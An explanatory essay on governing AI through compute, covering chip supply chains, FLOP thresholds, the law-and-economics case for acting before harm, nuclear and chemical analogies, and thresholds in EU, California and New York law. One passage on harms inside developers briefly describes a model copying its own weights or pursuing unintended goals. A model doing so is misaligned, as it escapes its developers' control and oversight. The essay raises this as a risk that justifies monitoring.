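# Allocating computing power and enforcing rules on its use: how governments act on AI before harms and benefits appear

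## What compute is, and what it means to govern AI through it

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). It is physical, unlike most of what AI companies work with. Somebody has to make the chips, house them, supply the electricity and decide what they will work on, and a government can intervene at any of those points. It can allocate compute, steering it towards some researchers, companies or countries and away from others, or it can use its control over compute to enforce rules on AI developers. Specialists call both of these compute governance. Governments were practising it before most of the theory was written. They ran public supercomputing programmes for decades, and the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

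### From a single operation to a data centre

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training a large model takes so many that people count them in powers of ten. 10^26 FLOP, a number that recurs in AI law, is a hundred million billion billion operations.

AI chips are data-centre processors that do this arithmetic in parallel. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000 and has a peak speed of roughly 990 trillion operations a second. Training runs fall well short of that peak because chips spend time idle until data arrives or other chips finish. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, assume that a run achieves 30% of peak speed. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 39 days to perform 10^26 FLOP.

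Developers train leading models on clusters of thousands of chips, connected by links fast enough for the whole cluster to work as a single machine. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. The largest in November 2026 was Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Tennessee, which Epoch AI had projected to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. (A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed divided by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.) A site of that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three and a half days.

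Developers spend compute on training, research experiments and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) divides training into pretraining on text and then reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Before training, researchers use compute for trial runs that test their ideas for better methods. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that they cannot find out which ideas work without it. Inference is running a finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff.

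The training run that produces a model can be a small part of the computing its developer does. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, according to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as the forum user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic probably had the use of a million or more H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to a tentative estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 30% of peak speed, a million H100-equivalents perform more than 90 times 10^26 FLOP in a year. Most of that computing must go to experiments and to serving customers.

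Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Developers spend this much because more compute has reliably produced better models. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws. As training compute grows, a model's error at its basic task, such as predicting the next word of a text, falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. The laws are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which can appear suddenly, as Sastry and colleagues point out.

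### The chain from chip factory to harm or benefit

Compute affects the public through a long series of steps. A factory makes chips, and a buyer installs them in a data centre. A developer uses the data centre to do research and train a model. Somebody deploys the model, people use it, and harm or benefit follows. "Upstream" means nearer to the factory, and "downstream" means nearer to the harm or benefit. Governments have policy instruments for almost every step.

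| Link | What happens there | Instruments that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | A few firms make chips with highly specialised machines | Subsidies for new factories; export licences for the machines |
| Chip | Sellers ship chips to buyers | Export licences for chips; chip features that report or restrict use |
| Data centre | Operators install chips and often rent them out | Cloud rules, such as identity checks on customers; free or subsidised computing time |
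| Training and research | Developers run experiments and train models | Caps on research compute |
| Model | The developer holds a finished set of weights | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| Deployment | A company offers the model to users | Conditions on release |
| Use | People and firms put the model to work | Ordinary law, for example on fraud or hacking |
| Harm or benefit | Somebody gains or suffers | Liability and fines |

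The placing of these measures along the chain is approximate. A chip feature is built in at the factory but operates in whatever data centre the chip ends up in. A cap on research compute changes what the developer does with its chips without moving them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 66% of its compute to make its models more capable. Under the paper's proposal, that share would fall to 20%, while 51% would go to serving customers. The chain also loops back on itself, since developers now use finished models to help build the next ones.

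Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: SpaceXAI itself, the coding-software company Cursor, and Anthropic. A rule that binds the site's operator therefore affects all three companies, even though two of them own none of the site.

Regulators that act later in the chain from chips to models know more but can do less. Nobody can tell by inspecting chips whether they will be used to help design a pathogen or to rank holiday photographs. Once a model exists, testers can find out some of what it does, but the model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it.

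### Why compute, and not data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues base the case for governing AI through compute on four properties: outsiders can detect it, its holders can withhold it, people can count it, and few firms make it. They rate compute "high" on all four. They don't rate the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) "high" on any, and they rate trained models "high" only for the small number of firms that produce them. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and evidence from 2026 supports some of them better than others.

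Detection works well for big sites because an AI data centre can cover several football fields, needs permits and a large power supply, and gives off a great deal of heat. Outsiders can also estimate how much computing power a site holds. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about chip supply to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and supplies them with 170 megawatts. That makes it about 7% of the size of Colossus 2. Satellite images cannot distinguish a training run from a search engine, so a government that wants to know what the machines are doing needs reports from the operator or some way of monitoring the work itself.

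A chip is a physical object that only a limited number of people can use at once, so whoever has it can refuse access to everyone else, most crudely by unplugging it. Published data and algorithms are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. But chips are small enough to smuggle in a suitcase. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from November 2026, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute.

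A range that wide is also a reason for caution about counting compute. Compute is easy to count inside a data centre, where the number of chips and their speed, memory and connection bandwidth are known. Talent has no comparable measure (citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary by field). But analysts abroad have to estimate compute from customs records and production figures. Even an exact count of operations per second would be an incomplete measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 finding that capacity for agentic inference, the running of models that carry out tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The index behind the first figure also includes memory and communication between chips.

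Concentration is the property most likely to change over time, and since 2024 it has changed unevenly. Manufacturing is about as concentrated as it was then. ASML, in the Netherlands, is still the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on a chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. High-bandwidth memory, perhaps the tightest bottleneck in late 2025, comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

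AI chip design is less concentrated in one company than the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues suggests. The paper put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip it sells, at over 90%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and over 66% of the computing capacity. The later figures also include chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the difference does not establish that Nvidia's share has fallen. But a rule that applied only to Nvidia would miss a substantial share of AI chips. Google's supplier Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's chips between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

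China is building a second supply chain for AI chips. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and its Ascend chips, which come from separate factories, made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. The Chinese supply chain is short of memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. For now, governments with influence over TSMC, ASML and the memory makers therefore have leverage over most new AI compute, but not all.

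### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

A government can use these properties to strengthen three governance capacities, which Sastry and colleagues say they identified by trial and error. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using AI, and how. Governments could increase it by requiring cloud companies to report very large computing jobs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, which would also increase visibility. Allocation is the ability to direct AI development by changing which actors and projects get compute, and how much. Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to violations of rules about AI. In the wide sense it includes ordinary fines and prosecutions, but compute-based enforcement works through the supply of chips, the companies that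 rent them out, or the chips themselves.

Allocation and enforcement overlap. A regulator can penalise a company for breaking a safety rule by cutting its supply of chips, which changes who gets compute. Enforcing a rule on the use of compute can also change who gets it. For example, if a cloud company may rent out enough compute for a large deployment only to developers whose models have passed an audit, compute moves from developers who fail audits to developers who pass.

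A decision about access to computing power is mainly allocation if it depends on who the recipients are or what they will probably do, and mainly enforcement if it depends on whether they have complied with a rule. Export controls can be both, since a government may refuse chips to a country to limit what it can build and also to respond to something it has done.

### A blunt tool, upstream

Sastry and colleagues support compute governance but concede, in proposing one of their safeguards, that it "is often a blunt tool, and generally functions upstream of the risks" it addresses and the benefits it seeks, especially when it takes the form of allocation or enforcement. They advise keeping such controls for harms that justify prevention, above all those too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. Some of the same researchers repeated the point almost word for word in two shorter pieces,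 *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) and *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). The first also mentions that several of the original paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and calls suspicion for that reason healthy.

The sentence makes two claims, and one can be true without the other. A control is "upstream" if it acts on an input before anyone has seen the result, and "blunt" if it cannot separate good uses from bad ones. Acting early tends to make a control blunt, because allocation requires reliable advance information about who will do good or harm, and most users of compute do some mixture of useful, harmless and harmful things. But a chip that worked normally except in very large clusters would act early and still leave small users alone.

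Sastry and colleagues introduce enforcement partly as a remedy for the bluntness of allocation, because a regulator could restrict particular workloads instead of denying chips to whole countries. A few pages later in the paper, they describe enforcement as blunt too. Both can be true, since the more precise methods were speculative in 2024 and the methods already available to governments were coarse. Some enforcement through compute also affects only one user, after harm has begun, as when investigators trace a fraud to a model on rented chips and the cloud company shuts that customer down.

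## When it is right to act before harm occurs

Most accident law is ex post, meaning that it applies after someone has been harmed. A driver who injures somebody pays damages, and the prospect of paying makes other drivers more careful. Ex ante rules, such as permits, safety standards and bans, apply before any harm occurs. Controls on compute are nearly always ex ante, so the case for them depends partly on when it is a mistake to wait, a question economists of law have studied since the 1970s.

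An authority that acts after harm occurs only has to measure it, while one that acts beforehand has to predict how much harm will occur, to whom and when (Logue 2016, *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation*). Anyone who wants to regulate early has to show that something outweighs this large advantage of waiting.

### Monitoring precautions or injuries

The economist Donald Wittman described the choice in 1977 as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. For example, a government can check how fast people drive or charge them for their crashes. Kessler (2010), summarising Wittman in the *Introduction* to a volume on regulation and litigation, writes that litigation may be the worse choice when monitoring injuries and assigning responsibility for them costs more than monitoring precautions. Some AI harms fit that description. If a criminal uses a copied model to help design a pathogen,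 investigators may never learn that a model was used, or which one.

Wittman's inputs were precautions, which compute is not. In Logue's example of a polluting factory, the owner can take too little care to clean up the smoke or engage in too much activity by making too many goods. A required safety test raises an AI developer's level of care, while a limit on chips reduces the amount of AI development without changing the level of care. An argument for acting early is therefore an argument for controlling compute only if compute is a good way to find the developers who should be taking care, or if AI development is too dangerous even when they take it.

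### Shavell's four conditions

Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School gave the standard account of when regulation beats liability. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an article that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, compares the two on four grounds:

- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether the party causing the harm could pay for all of it
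- whether anybody would sue
- how much each system costs to run

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), expresses the first three mathematically. A party spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society does best when the party minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under liability, the party minimises its own expected costs, *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the value of everything the party owns. A firm with $50 million and an even chance of escaping a lawsuit behaves as though no accident could cost more than $25 million.

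The regulator in the model has a different weakness, which is that it knows the average harm parties might cause but cannot tell one party from another. It therefore sets the same standard for all of them, and safe parties spend too much on care while dangerous ones spend too little. In Shavell's numerical example, potential harms range from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard requires everybody to spend $86.12. Liability does better than this standard if parties own $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a suit, or own $70,000 and face a 65% chance. The standard does better if they own $60,000 and face a 50% chance.

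Usually the best policy is to use both regulation and liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard ($70 in the case with the richest parties), because the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous parties above it. But if the parties' assets or the chance of a suit are low enough, liability adds nothing and the regulator needs the full standard. The evidence on combining the two is mixed. Kessler describes a study of vaccines, which found that prices fell and safety did not change after a 1988 programme sharply reduced manufacturers' liability. He also describes a study of disabled workers, which found that two overlapping systems cost less than either would suggest on its own.

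AI developers know far more about their own models than any ministry does, which is one reason to prefer liability. In Shavell's extended model, the regulator can know something that the parties don't, and regulation does better than liability when the true risk is much higher than the parties believe. A government with secret information about biological weapons might be in that position. For the largest risks, though, neither developers nor governments have a record of past disasters to learn from.

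New technology also makes liability less predictable. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) studies firms, such as those in genetic engineering, that do not know how much care a court will later require of them. These firms may take too little care or too much, depending on how uncertain they are and what care costs. A minimum standard set in advance can correct part of this error.

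People are unlikely to sue when harm is hard to trace, is spread thinly over many people or appears years later. This can be true even of harm in hospitals, which keep records. Kessler reports that the Harvard Medical Practice Study examined 30,000 patients' records from 1984 and found that only one in fifteen patients injured by negligence received compensation.

The case for liability seems strongest on administrative cost. Courts are needed only when harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* considers liability the more effective system for very improbable events because it is cheaper to administer. This is a difficulty for advocates of early control, because the AI disasters they fear most may also be improbable.

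### An example with a trillion dollars at stake

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. It could halve the risk by spending $2 billion a year on security and testing. Victims would certainly sue, but they could not recover more than the firm's $50 billion.

| Billions of dollars a year | Society | The firm |
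|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without the precaution | 10 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost with the precaution | 5 | 0.25 |
| Saving | 5 | 0.25 |
| Price of the precaution | 2 | 2 |
| Net gain or loss | +3 | −1.75 |

The precaution costs society less than the harm it would prevent, but the firm will refuse it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it cannot pay for all the harm. Raising the damages doesn't help. *The Case for Regulating Before Harms Occur*, an account in The Regulatory Review of work by the law professor Brian Galle, explains that a company with $10 million faces liquidation whether the penalty is $11 million or $100 million.

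An ex ante rule avoids the problem because the penalty only has to exceed the cost of the precaution. If the government orders the firm to take the precaution and can detect every refusal, any fine above $1.75 billion is enough. If inspectors catch only half of all refusals, the fine must exceed $3.5 billion, which the firm can still pay. A tax equal to the expected harm would also work, if someone could estimate it.

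The result depends heavily on two of the invented numbers, one of which is the firm's worth. A firm worth $400 billion would save $2 billion in expected liability by halving the risk, which is about the point where doing so becomes worthwhile. Alphabet, Google's parent company, passed $3 trillion in market value in 2025. By that measure, liability gives the richest developers sufficient reason to be careful. I would not put much weight on market value, though, because it depends on what investors expect a company to earn, and it would soon fall below $3 trillion if the company caused a trillion-dollar disaster.

 

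Managers may also discount a penalty that would come after they have left. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (Galle 2015) argues that ex post rules carry heavy social costs when limited-liability firms cause the harm. The Regulatory Review adds two of Galle's reasons: managers can move on before the penalty comes, and companies can lobby to reduce it. Logue accepts much of this and suggests compulsory liability insurance, so that firms would pay premiums in advance. For a trillion-dollar harm, this would also require an insurer able to pay the claim.

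The result also depends heavily on the probability of a catastrophe. The precaution stops being worth $2 billion once the yearly risk falls below 0.4%. At one in 100,000, halving the risk would save society only $5 million a year. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe nearly that accurately, so the calculation cannot settle whether the precaution is worthwhile. It does show that cheap precautions need much less evidence than expensive ones. A measure with the same effect that cost $200 billion a year would be justified only if the yearly risk were at least 40%.

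Regulators can make ex ante rules more efficient even with incomplete information. According to The Regulatory Review, Galle calculates that correctly sorting harms into two or three rough categories could remove as much as 90% of the inefficiency of such rules. This is encouraging for compute thresholds, which sort models into rough categories, but only if those categories reflect how dangerous the models are reasonably well.

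### Why rules on deployment may not be enough

A government could act before harm occurs by regulating the release and use of finished models instead of chips. Most product regulation works this way. Sastry and colleagues expect any system for governing the most capable models to include rules on deployment, but argue that these rules cannot prevent the most severe harms without rules on development as well.

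Finding every copy of a model is difficult because one copy needs little compute to run. This was true even of strong models in 2025. In January of that year, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, which could run on a single server with eight high-end AI chips. Satellites cannot detect a server of that size. Harms that need thousands of copies working at once, such as large-scale fraud, are easier to detect because somebody has to supply the chips. Sastry and colleagues note that compute can reveal who has the largest capacity for inference, but reveals little about small users.

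Weights can also leak from the company that made them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Sastry and colleagues worry more about hackers and insiders who steal weights for criminals or hostile states, on whom legal penalties have little effect. Since then, developers have openly published the weights of models somewhat behind the best, so anyone content with those has no need to steal. A rule on deployment can forbid publication but cannot retrieve weights that have already spread, so it has to take effect while the developer still holds the only copy. It also doesn't restrain developers in countries that allow publication.

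Sastry and colleagues argue that a regulator who concentrates on sensitive deployments, such as models that control a power grid, or on very popular ones could miss some harms, because the damage may have nothing to do with a deployment's size or setting. One user in one conversation could obtain the design of a pathogen and send it to others. This argument holds for harms that spread by themselves, including computer viruses, but not for most ordinary harms. A biased hiring tool, for example, does its damage where an employer uses it, and a regulator can investigate it there.

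Finally, harm could begin inside the developer, before a model is released. A model with access to a company's private code might copy its own weights or pursue goals that nobody intended. Sastry and colleagues presented this in 2024 as a risk from future models, and it has become more pressing now that developers use their models to help build the next ones. Legislators can extend deployment rules to internal use, although a regulator can only check models it knows about. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, required the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

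These steps make a good case for overseeing development when a single copy could do catastrophic harm, but a weaker case for rationing chips. Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulators need to be able to detect and monitor development, and that compute is probably the most practical input to track. A government could accept all of this and require large developers to report their training runs and submit to inspection, without denying anyone chips.

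### Uranium and chemical precursors

Governments already control the ingredients of some dangerous technologies. Sastry and colleagues mention nuclear materials and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers certain toxic chemicals and their precursors.

Uranium is the closer parallel in one way, because a bomb needs a scarce material that takes a large industrial plant to produce. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons designers generally want around 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert material to weapons, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the Pakistani engineer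 Abdul Qadeer Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls made a bomb slower and harder to build, but nobody knows how many more states would have one without them.

Chemical controls deal more directly with the problem of telling good uses from bad. Thiodiglycol is a precursor of mustard gas and also an ingredient of some inks. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets industry use it, but plants that handle more than a tonne a year must declare what they do. A reporting threshold for compute likewise exempts small users and requires large ones to explain their use. Syria showed the limits of this method. After it joined the convention in 2013, international investigators found that its air force had dropped chlorine, which is not on the convention's control lists and is used in waterworks worldwide. A compute threshold would also miss dangerous models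 that take little compute to train.

The comparison between uranium and AI compute fails in several ways. Every bomb needs its own uranium, but a developer can copy a trained model without training it again. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses and AI chips have many, so mistakes in controlling chips do more harm. Sastry and colleagues cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's 2023 objection that nuclear weapons were physical, countable objects, whereas AI is digital. Inspectors can still count the chips used for training, but this helps only until the training run ends.

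Controlling chips has one advantage over controlling uranium, because an AI chip falls behind newer ones within a few years, while uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions. A state cut off from new chips therefore falls steadily further behind states that can still get them, even if nobody takes away the chips it has.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nuclear policy as a model for AI. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, and recommend making society more resilient to AI misuse and failure.

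They object partly because restrictions would be hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling, so a government would have to watch more and more people ever more closely to keep the restrictions in place. They also think the restrictions would be dangerous if they worked. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, everybody depends on those companies, and a single flaw or theft affects all of society at once. Fewer outsiders can study the models and find their faults.

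Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the model is the right place to stop misuse. A persuasive email may be an advertisement or an attempt to steal a password, and the model that writes it often lacks the information to distinguish the two. Mail filters, browsers and banks have more of the context and can block the attack whoever wrote the message. Because organisations take years or decades to adopt a new technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have time to adjust. They consider estimates of the probability of catastrophe too speculative to justify drastic restrictions. They prefer measures that would help under many different assumptions, such as stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government.

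In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation more exactly as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy their effects. To counter AI-assisted attacks on a power grid, for example, it could threaten attackers with prosecution, repair the grid's software and keep spare equipment ready. Bernardi and colleagues consider adaptation increasingly necessary as the number of capable developers grows, and note that restrictions on AI systems hinder good uses as well as bad ones.

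Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments should prepare for a dangerous AI capability before it spreads widely, since they cannot stop the spread indefinitely without very intrusive controls. When a leading developer first reaches such a capability, few others can match it, but the cost of doing so falls until almost anybody can. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. If a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, governments could use the buffer to improve the screening of DNA orders and the detection of outbreaks.

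### What early control can add

These proposals also include action before harm occurs. Repairing a power grid before anyone attacks it is an ex ante measure, though it intervenes much later than controls on chip production. Screening DNA orders is a control on an input, but in biology instead of AI. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a complement to controls on AI systems, and two of them, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, also worked on the compute paper with Sastry.

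The argument from slow adoption is weakest for the harms that most concern supporters of compute governance. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but an attacker can try a new model without a committee's approval, and a developer can use one in its own research before the rest of the economy adopts it.

Some defences also take longer than others. A software company can write a patch within days, although some customers will take years to install it. New vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better ventilation take much longer to provide, and some may not arrive within Toner's buffer. In that case, a control that lengthens the buffer is useful even if it eventually fails. If the compute needed for some dangerous capability falls tenfold a year, an actor with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the capability a year after the leader, and an actor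 with a hundredth would reach it two years after. Cutting an actor's compute from a tenth to a hundredth of the leader's would therefore delay the actor by a year, provided that it cannot steal the leader's weights or download somebody else's. Whether that delay justifies the control depends on how many vaccines, filters and inspectors a government can put in place during the extra year.

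## Why compute is an imprecise measure of risk and benefit

A limit on compute delays a dangerous capability only if the capability needs a lot of compute. Developers can easily estimate how much arithmetic went into training a model. They usually multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six, because each token takes about six operations per weight. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10^25 operations (FLOP) to train. Predicting what the model can do from that figure is much harder, and predicting whom it will hurt or help is harder still.

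### From arithmetic to harm

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, divide the connection between training compute and risk into three links. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, the prediction error that scaling laws describe. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each link has exceptions. For example, some models became worse at certain tasks as they grew. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds, but they call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

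The correlation between compute and risk can be much weaker than any of the three links between them. Suppose that each link had a correlation of 0.8, which is strong, and that each step depended only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody has measured the real correlations, and the one between capability and risk may be well below 0.8.

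Models with the same training compute differ in capability partly because of algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. For example, one developer might use 2 × 10^26 FLOP with published methods, while a rival uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP with private methods that are six times as efficient. The rival would get the equivalent of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the better model, but only the first developer would cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Training data also matter, since a model trained on no virology will be less useful to someone trying to make a virus. Developers also improve models after pretraining, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Finally, a model can solve harder problems if its user pays for more inference, which lets it reason for longer or try again.

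Harm also depends on who uses the model and what prevents misuse. Two companies could offer identical models, one through accounts that it monitors for dangerous requests and the other as a free download. The chance of misuse would differ even though the training compute was the same. Heim and Koessler add that risk depends on how many people want to do harm and how capable they are, whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with attacks. A model that finds flaws in software is a greater threat to a hospital with ten-year-old computers than to a bank that installs patches overnight.

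Compute is no better as a measure of benefit. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about a thousand times as much. Two of AlphaFold's developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a later version of the system. A government that judged the value of AI systems by their training compute would have ranked AlphaFold near the bottom.

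### Two hundred training runs

A compute threshold sorts training runs into two groups, and both will contain misclassified runs. Suppose developers carry out 200 training runs in a year, 10 of them produce dangerous models, and a threshold covers the 40 largest runs.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Below the threshold | 2 | 158 | 160 |
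| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The threshold flags 80% of the dangerous runs, but only 20% of the runs it flags are dangerous. That is still far better than chance. Of the 40 runs it flags, eight are dangerous, while 40 runs picked at random would include two on average. It also correctly leaves 158 of the 190 harmless runs unflagged.

A threshold with those numbers could be accurate enough for requiring reports but not for banning runs, because a ban can cost far more. If each of the 40 developers has to file a report that costs $200,000 to prepare, the total is $8 million, or $1 million for every dangerous run found. If the government instead forbids all 40 runs, and each harmless one would have been worth $50 million, society loses $1.6 billion, or $200 million for every dangerous run stopped.

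Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A higher threshold might catch 15 runs, of which 6 (40%) are dangerous, but it would miss 4 dangerous runs instead of 2. The percentage of caught runs that are dangerous also depends on how common dangerous runs are. If only 10 runs in 2,000 were dangerous and the threshold caught the same proportion of each kind as in the table, about 2% of the runs it caught would be dangerous. In practice, legislators don't know any of these numbers when they choose a threshold.

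### Thresholds in law

The United States put the first compute threshold for AI models into effect. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Thresholds that governments have since adopted or proposed also impose duties rather than bans.

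| Law | Threshold | Main consequences | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report and report safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework and send the state risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
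| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| California AB 1 | 10^25 FLOP | Stricter versions of SB 53's duties, with outside evaluators placed inside companies | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |

The European threshold creates a presumption that a model above it poses "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it. In principle, regulators can therefore correct both kinds of mistake in the 200-run example. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers who break these rules.

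California's threshold is more rigid. Supporters of SB 53 narrowed the bill to overcome opposition as it went through the legislature. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, they excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. The legislature acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

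AB 1 is one such proposal. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, "actual enforcement" and a threshold ten times lower. The bill also adds AI systems that improve themselves to SB 53's list of catastrophic risks. The state attorney general co-sponsors it, and Mowshowitz expects it to pass in similar form, but the legislature had only just received it in December 2026.

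New York's law resembles SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's usual one. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered any model trained on the outputs of a larger covered model, if the computing for that training cost more than $5 million.

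### The dispute over a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, mostly on practical grounds, as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. Regulators need a measure that is available early. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, but nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists or count its users before release. A cloud company can check the compute figure from the number of chips used and the hours they ran, without reading its customer's data. Using less compute to escape the rule normally also makes the model worse.

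Cost also rises with compute, so a threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 cost $7 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. If the chips run at 30% of peak speed, the larger run costs nearly $170 million at the same rental price. University laboratories and most start-ups could not afford the larger run at either estimate.

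Because compute is a crude filter, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger only light duties, such as notification, testing and risk assessment. They also accept a few precautions, especially securing the model's weights, provided that a developer can drop them if the model turns out to be safe. Regulators should base anything more burdensome on more exact evidence, such as a second test of the model's abilities. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, without presuming that each platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler also think that most AI rules should not depend on compute, since breaches of copyright and privacy, for example, can happen with a model of any size.

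In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker concluded that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), because the relationship between compute and risk is poorly understood and keeps changing. Small models often outperform older ones trained with far more compute, so a threshold written into law soon stops identifying the models legislators meant to cover.

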